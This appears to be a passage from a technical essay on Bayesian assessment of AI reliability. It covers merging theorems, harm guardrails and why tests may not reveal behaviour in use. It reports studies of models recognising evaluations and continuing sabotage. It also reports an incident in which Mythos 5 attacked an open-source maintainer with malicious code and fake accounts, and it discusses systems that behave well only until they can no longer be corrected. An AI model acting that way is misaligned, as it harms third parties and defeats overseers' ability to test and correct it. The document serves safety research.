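Counting failures also requires someone to recognise them, which in daily use can take months or never happen. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) monitor a classifier using only its inputs. They train its last layer to give a probability distribution over predictions, so they can draw many slightly different versions of the classifier. On familiar data, they repeatedly measure how strongly the most divergent version disagrees with the original. They then take the same measurement on new inputs and raise an alarm if the disagreement exceeds nearly all the earlier values.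 They want the alarm to respond only to new inputs that make the classifier less accurate. They tested the method on images and hospital records, among other data, and proved guarantees under assumptions about the change and the correct answers. Some such assumption is necessary because the measurement uses only the inputs and the classifier. If the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same, the failure rate can rise without affecting the disagreement.

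## What survives when the prior covers changing processes

Change-point models, hidden-state models and fixed share each give credence to particular ways a chance of failure can change. All are priors over whole sequences of results, and a single theorem covers them. If the prior gives any positive credence to the process that produces the results, the assessor's forecasts become accurate, however irregular that process is, though the assessor may never find out which hypothesis is true.

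### Hypotheses about whole sequences

A hypothesis about a changing process gives each trial a chance of failure that can depend on everything that happened earlier. For example, a system might fail on 1% of trials in general but on 20% of those that directly follow a failure. The probability of a record under such a hypothesis *H* is a product of conditional chances:

$$H(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} H(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1}).$$

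An assessor with prior credence *w*ᵢ in each hypothesis *H*ᵢ on a countable list assigns the record the probability *P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*H*ᵢ. Conditionalisation still gives a posterior credence of *w*ᵢ*H*ᵢ/*P* in *H*ᵢ.

A prior that covers changing processes can learn from the order of results, which an exchangeable prior ignores. Consider again the service that alternates between failure rates of 1% and 5%, switching at requests 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Suppose an assessor gives this pattern a prior credence of one in a million and spreads the rest over constant rates. By request 10,000, the pattern's log likelihood is on average 23 nats above that of the best constant rate, 4.6%. Subtracting 13.8 nats for the prior odds leaves typical odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the pattern.

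### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. Let *Q* be the true process and *P* the assessor's prior over records, both countably additive. The theorem requires *Q* to be absolutely continuous with respect to *P*, which means that every event with positive probability under *Q* also has positive probability under *P*. Then, with chance 1,

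$$\sup_A \,\bigl|\,P(A \mid x_1 \dots x_t) - Q(A \mid x_1 \dots x_t)\,\bigr| \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

Here *A* can be any event, including one about the infinite future, such as "the failures will stop for good". The trials need not be independent or alike.

The condition holds whenever the assessor has some positive prior credence *a* in the true process. The prior is then a mixture *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*R*, so *P*(*A*) is at least *a* times *Q*(*A*) for every event *A*. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this having a grain of truth. A grain of truth is sufficient but not necessary. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike 2016) gives an example in which a system succeeds with chance 2/3 on each trial until its first failure, and with chance 1/2 afterwards. Someone certain that the chance is always 1/2 has no credence in this process, but the first failure will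 eventually come with chance 1, and all their forecasts after it are correct.

The theorem holds because the likelihood ratio of *Q* to *P* converges to a positive number when *Q* is true. Once the ratio is close to that limit, later results can barely change it, which is possible only if *P* and *Q* assign nearly the same probabilities to those results.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary too, and that the theorem can fail for credences that are only finitely additive. Two such probability assignments can agree about every finite record and disagree about infinite ones. An assessor who gives each of them 50% credence has a grain of truth if either is correct, but no data will ever favour one over the other.

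### Strong and weak merging

Strong merging means agreement about all future events. Kalai and Lehrer also defined weak merging, which requires agreement only about the next trial or, equivalently, about any fixed number of further trials. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026) study weak merging in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*.

A system that cannot fail illustrates the difference. As successes accumulate, an assessor with a uniform prior over constant failure rates grows more confident that the next trial will succeed, but their credence that the system will never fail stays at zero, so their forecasts merge with the truth only weakly. If the prior also gave some credence to a failure rate of exactly zero, it would contain a grain of truth and the merging would be strong.

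Leike points out that the uniform prior merges weakly with every constant rate, while no prior can merge strongly with all of them. If the true rate is 1%, the long-run frequency of failure is exactly 1% with chance 1. A prior can give positive credence to only countably many exact values, so it must give zero credence to most of them. An assessor who cares about the next thousand requests loses little by having only weak merging.

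Leike also discusses an even weaker notion, almost weak merging, which allows bad forecasts to continue forever as long as their share of all forecasts tends to zero. For example, a forecaster watching a system that never fails might correctly predict success except on increasingly rare trials, when they give success a 50% chance. Whether this is good enough depends on which trials get the bad forecasts.

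The size of the grain of truth limits how wrong the forecasts can be in total. Because *P* gives every record at least *a* times its true probability, the log likelihood ratio of *Q* to *P* cannot exceed ln(1/*a*). Its average is the sum, over all trials, of the expected divergence of the forecast from the true chance, so that sum cannot exceed ln(1/*a*) either. If *a* is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the limit is 13.9 nats. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.0141 nats to the sum, so the expected number of such trials with a forecast that low or lower is at most about 985, however long the record grows.

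The limit restricts how many bad forecasts there are, but not when they occur. If the true hypothesis agrees with a more credible rival for the first million trials and then disagrees, most of the bad forecasts come after the million good ones. For a changing process, a long run of accurate forecasts therefore does not guarantee that the next ones will be accurate.

Guessing outcomes is easier than forecasting chances. Leike compares two people who watch a process with a 1/3 chance of producing a one. The first knows this chance, and the second is sure it is 1/4. Both always guess zero, so they make the same number of mistakes, although their credences never merge. If a system rarely fails, someone who always guesses "success" will usually be right, even if they don't know the failure rate.

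### Accurate forecasts from the wrong hypothesis

If the data are i.i.d. and the prior covers countably many distinct hypotheses and gives the true one positive probability, credence in the true hypothesis tends to 1. Bengio and colleagues show that this convergence can fail when the data are not i.i.d., even if the forecasts are perfect.

Their counterexample has two hypotheses that differ only about the first trial. That trial has a 5% chance of failure under the true hypothesis and is certain to fail under the rival. Under both, every later trial has a 1/2 chance of failure, whatever happened before. If the prior odds are even and the first trial fails, which has a 5% chance of happening, credence in the true hypothesis drops from 50% to 4.8% and stays there, because no later trial distinguishes the hypotheses. All the forecasts from the second trial on are still correct, since both hypotheses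 give the same ones.

Bengio and colleagues argue that convergence needs i.i.d. data. The example with the unusual first trial supports this claim, but they instead cite the example of a fair coin and an assessor who considers only two equally wrong biases. The tosses in that example are i.i.d., so it does not support the claim. Convergence fails there only because the true bias has no prior credence.

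Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, judge convergence by forecasts rather than by credence in the true hypothesis, because different hypotheses can give the same forecasts from some point on. The choice between such hypotheses makes no difference to an assessor who only wants to know how likely the next trial is to fail, but it matters when they imply different things about conditions that have not yet arisen.

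### A floor under credence in the truth

Credence in the true hypothesis need not rise to 1, but it is unlikely to fall to a small fraction of its prior value. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for any *δ* between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the posterior credence in the true hypothesis never falls below *δ* times its prior credence. If the prior credence is 10% and *δ* is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the credence stays at or above 0.5% forever. The result holds for any countable list of hypotheses about sequences, provided the true one has positive prior credence.

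The proof follows the inverse of that credence. Let *w*ₜ be the credence in the truth after *t* trials and let *W*ₜ = 1/*w*ₜ. Write *Q*(*x*) for the true chance of the next result *x* given the record so far, and *P*(*x*) for the assessor's credence in it. By Bayes' theorem, the result *x* multiplies *w*ₜ by *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*), and so multiplies *W*ₜ by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). Averaging over the possible results with their true chances gives

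$$E[W_{t+1}] \;=\; W_t \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0} Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \;=\; W_t \sum_{x:\,Q(x)>0} P(x) \;\le\; W_t.$$

A quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far, is called a supermartingale. For one that is never negative, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how likely it is ever to become large:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sup_t W_t \ge \lambda\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

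Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. Suppose *W* is the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Someone could buy at *W*₀ and sell if the price ever reaches *W*₀/*δ*. If the chance of reaching that price were greater than *δ*, the plan would make money on average, which is impossible. So if *λ* is set to *W*₀/*δ*, the probability that *W* ever reaches *λ* is at most *δ*. *W* reaches *λ* when *w* falls to *δ* times its prior value.

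This guarantee covers all times at once, so the assessor can check as often as they like. It is also nearly the best possible. In the example with the unusual first trial, if the true hypothesis has a prior credence of 1%, there is a 5% chance that its credence drops to 0.0505% and stays there, barely above the floor of 0.05%.

### The most pessimistic credible hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues use this floor to extend their guardrail to an AI agent whose data are not i.i.d. If the guardrail can list the hypotheses that might reasonably be true, it can assess each action by the highest chance of harm under any of them.

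The list depends on a cut-off *α* between 0 and 1. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior credence and keeps a hypothesis if its credence is at least *α* times the combined credence of itself and all those ranked above it:

$$I^\alpha = \Bigl\{\, i_n \;:\; w(i_n) \,\ge\, \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(i_m) \Bigr\}.$$

The combined credence is never more than 1, so every hypothesis with a credence of at least *α* stays on the list. Let *w*₀ be the prior credence in the truth. If *α* is less than *δw*₀, the floor guarantees with probability at least 1 − *δ* that the true hypothesis is always on the list. The true chance of harm from any action at any time is then no higher than the highest chance assigned by a hypothesis on the list.

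They also give a bound that needs no list. It is the largest product of a hypothesis's posterior credence and its chance of harm, divided by *δw*₀. Because *δw*₀ is usually tiny, this bound is often far above 1 and therefore useless.

The guarantee can require a very small cut-off. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior credence of 2⁻²⁰, as it might if describing it took 20 bits and the prior halved with every extra bit. For *δ* = 0.05, the cut-off must be below 0.05 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 4.8 in 100 million. Any hypothesis with at least that much credence can then block an action on its own. Even if the leading hypothesis has 50% credence, the list can contain up to about 14.5 million hypotheses under the formula.

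Evidence that bears on a rival hypothesis can still remove it after a moderate number of trials. If a system fails on 0.1% of trials, and a rival with a rate of 1% starts with the same weight as the true hypothesis, the rival takes about 2,500 trials on average to fall below that cut-off. Each extra bit in the description of the true hypothesis halves the cut-off and adds only about 100 trials.

The serious problem is that a rival hypothesis may match the truth on everything observed so far and still predict disaster if the agent takes some new action. More of the same data will never rule it out. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. Blocking the action makes the problem worse, because the agent then gets no evidence that the action is safe. Leike describes a similar trap for agents that maximise reward. If their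 prior gives a high enough probability that leaving some policy leads to zero reward forever, they never leave it and never discover their mistake.

Applying the theorem also raises practical difficulties. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so *w*₀ is unknown and the designer must choose *α* by judging how complicated the truth could be. The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, but a real guardrail would probably estimate them with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might learn to exploit the errors.

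An agent might also interfere with the records of harm. Under one hypothesis, the guardrail is trying to predict harm itself, and under another, whatever the recording device registers as harm. The odds between these hypotheses stay the same as long as the device works, but if it fails, the evidence favours the second. With a small enough *α*, both are very likely to be on the list until the first failure. If tampering with the device counts as harm under the first hypothesis, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt.

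### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has. A hidden list marks some features as valuable, and an arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists, updates after each reward, and tends to choose arms it expects to give high rewards. The data are not i.i.d., because the agent's choices change as it learns.

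If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the average, over many random machines, of the best arm's mean reward. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues designed it this way to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

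The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, using several limits on the chance of an explosion. Each guardrail rejects an arm when its own estimate of that chance exceeds the limit.

| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true chance | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Averaging | The average over all hypotheses, weighted by credence | No explosions at low limits, frequent ones at higher limits, and generally less reward than cheating |
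| List, *α* near 0 | The highest chance on a long list | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejects almost every arm |
| List, *α* near 1 | The highest chance on a very short list | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejects an arm |
| I.i.d. version | The chance under the hypothesis with the largest product of credence and harm | About as cautious as the list with *α* near 0 |

A 10% limit on risk per step is unsafe even with perfect knowledge. If every step carried a 10% risk, about 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion.

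For the list guardrail, raising *α* at first increased both the reward and the number of explosions. At a limit of 10%, however, high values of *α* eventually reduced the reward because the machine exploded before the agent could collect much. With middling values, the list did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. The experiment therefore does not show that the more complicated method is better in practice.

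It also shows how little the guarantee covers. The true list of valuable features has a prior credence of 1/1,024, so for *δ* = 0.05 the cut-off must be below about 0.00005. With a cut-off above roughly 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without any guardrail, the estimates at large *α* exceeded the true chance of harm much more often than the theorem requires. However, they were usually too low for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, so the overestimates came mostly from less dangerous actions.

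### Finding a prior with a grain of truth

All of these guarantees assume some prior credence in the true process. One way to ensure this is to include every process that a computer program can describe. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does this and gives more credence to processes with shorter programs, roughly 2⁻ᴷ if the shortest program is *K* bits long. Leike shows that this prior merges strongly with every computable process. If the process is also deterministic and has a prior credence of 2⁻²⁰, someone who always guesses the more probable result will make at most 20 mistakes. Each mistake at least halves the probability that the prior gives to the record, and that probability can never fall below 2⁻²⁰.

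No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. The speed prior is a computable alternative that penalises programs for long running times as well as for length. For processes whose probabilities a program can estimate reasonably quickly, Leike derives only almost weak merging under this prior. Program length also depends on the programming language, and an unlucky choice can make the grain of truth extremely small, though still positive.

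The problem is harder when the process contains other learners. An accurate hypothesis about them has to describe their priors, which may in turn include hypotheses about the assessor. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, if their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. But it is hard to construct a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of Bayesian players who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using.

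Leike illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to uncertainty over these strategies is also of this kind, so both players have a grain of truth. Adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, means a grain of truth is no longer guaranteed, because the best response may fall outside the set.

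Leike's solution uses a reflective oracle, which programs can query about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold. The set of all processes that programs with this oracle can generate includes Bayesian players with priors over that same set, so each player's prior has a grain of truth.

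An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles step by step, though nobody can tell when an answer has become final. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) acknowledges that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adapts the approach to agents that are part of the world they predict. Its prior ranges over whole universes, which can contain agents that use the same prior.

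### Adding hypotheses during the inquiry

In practice, assessors start with a few hypotheses and think of others when the data look odd. Conditionalisation doesn't allow for this, because a hypothesis with no prior credence can never gain any. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed an "open-minded Bayesianism" that lets a person add hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether forecasts are still sure to converge once someone has added the true hypothesis. They are if the additions eventually stop, since the person is an ordinary Bayesian from then on, but convergence can fail if new hypotheses keep arriving.

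In the simplest version, the assessor may give a new hypothesis any posterior credence. Suppose the true chance of failure is 10%, but someone keeps proposing hypotheses on which the next trial is certain to fail. If the assessor gives each of them 15% credence, the forecast is at least 15% whenever one is proposed, so it never settles at 10%.

A stricter version sets aside a fixed reserve of prior credence at the start. Each new hypothesis takes its prior from what remains of the reserve, and the assessor calculates its posterior from how well it fits the old data. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that this can fail too, because people can tailor new hypotheses to the record. If 10 of 1,000 trials failed, a constant rate of 1% gives that exact record a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. A hypothesis invented afterwards can specify which trials failed and so give the record a probability of 1.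 With a prior credence of 5 × 10⁻²⁵, it would be about as credible as the true 1% rate. An endless series of such hypotheses, each forecasting the next trial badly, can keep distorting the assessor's forecasts.

This is surprising, because the true hypothesis keeps its share of the prior throughout. But the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies to the forecasts the assessor actually made, and a tailored hypothesis gets credit for predicting results that nobody used it to predict. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that multiplying the assessor's actual forecasts together may give probabilities that contain no grain of truth.

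Their remedy is to judge a new hypothesis only on future data. The assessor treats the hypothesis as if, until it was proposed, it had made the same forecasts as the assessor. It therefore enters with a credence equal to the share of the prior it took from the reserve, however well it fits the old record. The assessor's forecasts match those of a fixed prior in which every hypothesis copies the assessor's forecasts until someone proposes it. Once someone proposes the true hypothesis, it has a positive share of that prior, so weak merging follows.

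The drawback is that old evidence no longer counts for a new hypothesis. In the earlier example, a system's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2% after 10,000 trials. Suppose an assessor with a constant-chance model first thinks of a 2% rate after 11,000 trials and gives it 1% credence. The old record contains about 25 nats of evidence for a change, which would settle the matter at once if it counted. Under the new rule, the hypothesis needs roughly 200 further trials to reach even odds with the old model, whose forecast is still near 0.3%. This small delay is worth accepting for protection against tailored hypotheses, unless each failure has very serious consequences.

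Sterkenburg and de Heide prove convergence only for forecasts of the next trial. They expect strong merging to hold too but don't prove it. Their method also has no rule for when to look for new hypotheses, so the assessor still needs separate checks for drift. Someone also still has to think of the true hypothesis.

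## Hypotheses that agree in tests and differ in use

The merging theorem guarantees accurate forecasts of the results an assessor observes. Before a release, those results come from tests, but the assessor needs to forecast results in use. If two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to all test results but different probabilities to results in use, an assessor can forecast the next test perfectly and still learn nothing from the tests about which hypothesis is true.

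### A likelihood ratio of one

Suppose a system is either reliable, failing on one request in a million both in tests and in use, or test-dependent, failing on one request in a million in tests but on 20% of requests in use. Any record of test results has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. An assessor who starts with 5% credence in test dependence still has 5% after any number of tests. The assessor's predicted failure rate in use therefore stays at about 1% (0.05 × 20%), roughly 10,000 times the failure rate in tests.

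Test results cannot distinguish these two hypotheses, although results from use would do so within a few dozen requests. Tosses likewise cannot show whether a coin is a nickel or a dime, but the denomination does not affect later tosses. Test dependence, however, would make one in five requests fail after release.

A clean test can even raise credence in test dependence. Suppose the assessor also considers a third hypothesis, that the system is openly unreliable and fails on 1% of requests everywhere, and the system then passes all 500 tests. That result has a probability of about 0.7% if the system is openly unreliable and almost 1 under the other two hypotheses.

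| Hypothesis | Prior credence | After 500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 55% | 91.3% |
| Openly unreliable | 40% | 0.4% |
| Test-dependent | 5% | 8.3% |

The test removes nearly all the credence from open unreliability and leaves the odds between the other two hypotheses unchanged at 11 to 1. The predicted failure rate in use rises from 1.40% to 1.66%, because the test has nearly ruled out the mild problem and made the severe one more probable. If open unreliability had meant failing on 20% of requests, the same test would have lowered the prediction from 9% to 1.67%. Testing is valuable when the failures it can reveal are the main source of risk, but even then it could not bring that prediction below 1.67%.

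### Grue and context disasters

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a famous pair of hypotheses like this in 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit past observations equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman concluded that the preference for "green" must come from something other than fit with observations, and he pointed to the word's long history of use in predictions.

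Hardly anyone takes grue emeralds seriously, because an emerald's colour has no known connection to whether anyone has looked at it. Test dependence does have a plausible cause, since test requests often look different from users' requests, a language model's output depends on its whole input, and developers keep the models that score well. A person can therefore reasonably give grue emeralds negligible credence and test dependence 5%. The assessor can also investigate this cause by changing the features that mark a request as a test, which may make failures appear.

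The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "context disaster" for cases in which an AI system produces good outcomes during development and bad ones once it is more capable. This can happen even if the system does not recognise tests. In one of his examples, a system with the goal of producing smiles makes people happy because that is the best method available to it. Once it can manufacture tiny smiling faces, the same goal leads to catastrophe. In another example, the system works out that its developers would change its goals if it misbehaved, so it behaves well until they can no longer change them.

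Yudkowsky compares testing the second kind of system to asking a possible con man for five-dollar bills the day before a billion-dollar deal. An honest partner and a con man would both hand them over, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, objected that on this view no amount of testing could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepts this for short-term outward behaviour and says the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of the system's reasoning. His argument is strongest for a system that can imitate good behaviour almost perfectly. A clumsier system would sometimes give itself away, so ordinary tests would provide some evidence.

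### When the system misses some tests

Suppose a test-dependent system recognises 99% of tests and fails on 20% of the requests it does not recognise as tests. It then fails on 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, of all tests, and its hypothesis is identifiable after all. In general, if the system recognises a share *r* of tests and fails on a share *f* of the rest, the number of clean trials that divides the odds of test dependence by *k* is about

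$$n \approx \frac{\ln k}{f\,(1-r)}.$$

| Share of tests recognised | Failures predicted in tests | Clean trials to cut the odds twentyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 150 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 1,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.002% | 150,000 |

A twentyfold cut lowers the assessor's credence from 5% to about 0.26%, and the predicted failure rate in use to about 0.05%. A test failure would have a much larger effect in the other direction. At 99% recognition, one failure multiplies the odds of test dependence by about 2,000, which raises a 5% credence to 99%.

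The assessor rarely knows how well the system recognises tests. If every recognition rate from 0 to 100% is equally credible, 1,500 clean trials cut the odds of test dependence about 300-fold. The remaining credence is concentrated on recognition rates near 100%, with a mean of about 99.7%, so further trials of the same kind have less and less effect. If the assessor gives at least 10% of the credence in test dependence to perfect recognition, no number of clean trials can cut the odds more than tenfold.

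These figures also hold only if the system recognises or misses each test independently. Prompts in a test suite usually share a format, so a system that recognises one may recognise them all. If there is a 99% chance that it recognises the whole suite and a 1% chance that it recognises none of it, a clean record of any length lowers the odds by only 1%. Cutting the odds twentyfold would take about 300 separately designed suites, each long enough to expose a 20% failure rate. Under this assumption, testing in a new format lowers the odds far more than adding another thousand prompts in the old one.

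### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem about hypotheses that specify how a system would respond in every possible interaction. It has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses include some on which the system's responses depend on a signal correlated with testing.
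- At least two hypotheses give the same responses in all the tested interactions and different responses elsewhere.

No test of behaviour in those interactions can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's choices and the system's responses. The choices have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and by assumption so do the responses. Any test record is therefore as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

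The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of its third assumption, and the proof would work even without a signal that marks tests. It is useful because it shows what people must deny if they claim that tests have verified how a system behaves everywhere. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and does not conclude that testing is useless or that good test results indicate deception. Tests can still find failures and measure behaviour in the settings they cover. If the only credible hypotheses described systems too simple to represent context, test results might identify the true hypothesis.

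A simulation shows how much agents with similar test results can differ in use. An agent must cross a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in every test but in only half of the layouts in use. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, an agent designed to avoid lava everywhere failed in 0.009% of tests and 0.024% of uses. Another agent, which takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails, failed in 0.008% of tests and 48.4% of uses.

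Santos-Grueiro also trained a small open-weight language model to give one label when its instructions announced a test and another when they announced real use. It made no errors on new prompts, but when the announcements were reworded, it succeeded in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. About four fifths of the unsuccessful responses contained no valid label, so most of the drop reflects malfunction. In 1,440 cases with a reworded test announcement, the model never produced the label for real use. A tester who varied the wording this way would have found the model unreliable but not seen its other behaviour. The demonstration shows that a language model can satisfy the second assumption, but not how often ordinary training produces one that does.

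A system can behave differently in tests only if it receives information about whether it is in one, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in a test or in use, with the two equally likely beforehand. This measures, in nats, how much the observations reduce uncertainty about the setting. The probability of a failure can then differ between tests and use by at most

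$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

*I* must be at most 0.00005 nats to guarantee that the failure rates in tests and in use differ by no more than one percentage point. Complete certainty about the setting requires 0.693 nats. A system that never fails in tests and fails 20% of the time in use needs at least 0.075 nats, about a ninth of what certainty requires, so it could keep a clean test record while often mistaking use for a test.

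### Models that recognise tests

Whether actual models meet these conditions is an empirical question. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

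Much of the models' ability to tell tests from real requests came from sensitivity to format. When real requests were formatted like a benchmark and test requests were written in casual language, the best score fell to 0.622, and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance. Training models to follow instructions improved detection by 0.05 to 0.17, compared with about 0.07 from a tenfold increase in size.

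Nayan and colleagues then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, each in its original form and with four different framings. Compliance differed significantly from the original in only 21 of the 140 comparisons, though with 200 requests per comparison the study could have missed differences of a few percentage points. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real, and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Both statements lowered compliance by similar amounts, but if models were simply safer in tests, only the statement about grading should have done so.

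Other results from the same study conflict with that simple picture. A hypothetical framing raised one model's compliance by 30 points. In a separate experiment with another model and 2,587 pairs of prompts, calling the task hypothetical lowered clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%) because the other responses were ambiguous. The models best at detecting tests were also the least affected by how harmful requests were framed. However, all of these experiments were tests, and telling a model that the situation is real may not outweigh other evidence that it is being tested.

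A model's behavior may also depend on the purpose it attributes to a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often led the model to mention a test. It refused in 34.7% of responses that did not mention a test, 42.6% of those that described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% of those that described the user as testing its safety. The overall refusal rate was 44.7%. If the mentions caused the extra refusals, a model that never suspected a test in real use would comply with about 65% of these requests, compared with 55% in the test.

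The comparison does not establish that cause, because some requests may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse. When every request counts equally, the gap between no mention of a test and mention of a safety test shrinks from 45 to 35 points. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning, which can reveal cause and effect, but their paper is inconsistent about whether mentioning a safety test made the model more or less likely to comply.

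The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for more serious misconduct. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four of Anthropic's Claude models, which worked as research agents in 297 scenarios. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. When the task history already contained the start of a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never actively did so. All four could reliably tell the scenarios from real deployment data when asked, so AISI could not exclude that they would behave differently in real use. A model must be able to recognise a test before its behaviour can depend on being tested, but a reliable model can also have this ability.

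### The July 2026 incident and its replays

In July 2026 an AISI test affected real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

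According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because the task was very hard and in some runs a configuration error made it appear impossible within the rules. One agent also left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

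The incident raises the question of whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. AISI could not at first determine what the agent had understood. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this by replaying the attack without internet access. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code, then edited the summary of the model's earlier work. They made up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions.

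Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers asked it directly, with about four or more edits in place, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the rate at which it would ignore such an instruction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

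On this evidence, telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no observable difference to its behavior. That counts against the idea that it attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt. However, a replay is still a simulation, and the model may have given the edits less weight than other signs that the situation was artificial. Anthropic reviewed four other incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems from exercises that were supposed to be isolated. In replays of one of them, Mythos 5 continued despite several hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

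Newer models did better, but the improvement is hard to interpret because some suspected or recognised that they were being tested. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, who think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulations too often.

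Models can also behave worse when they suspect that a situation is artificial. In a simulated version of another incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. The simulation can't show whether they would be safer in real use than these figures indicate, or would call a real environment simulated whenever that let them finish the task.

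### Tests drawn from real use

If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, the obvious remedy is to make tests look like use. OpenAI's simulated deployments do this by having a new model continue real conversations. Reducing the recognition rate from 99.99% to 90% cuts the number of clean trials needed in the earlier example from 150,000 to 150.

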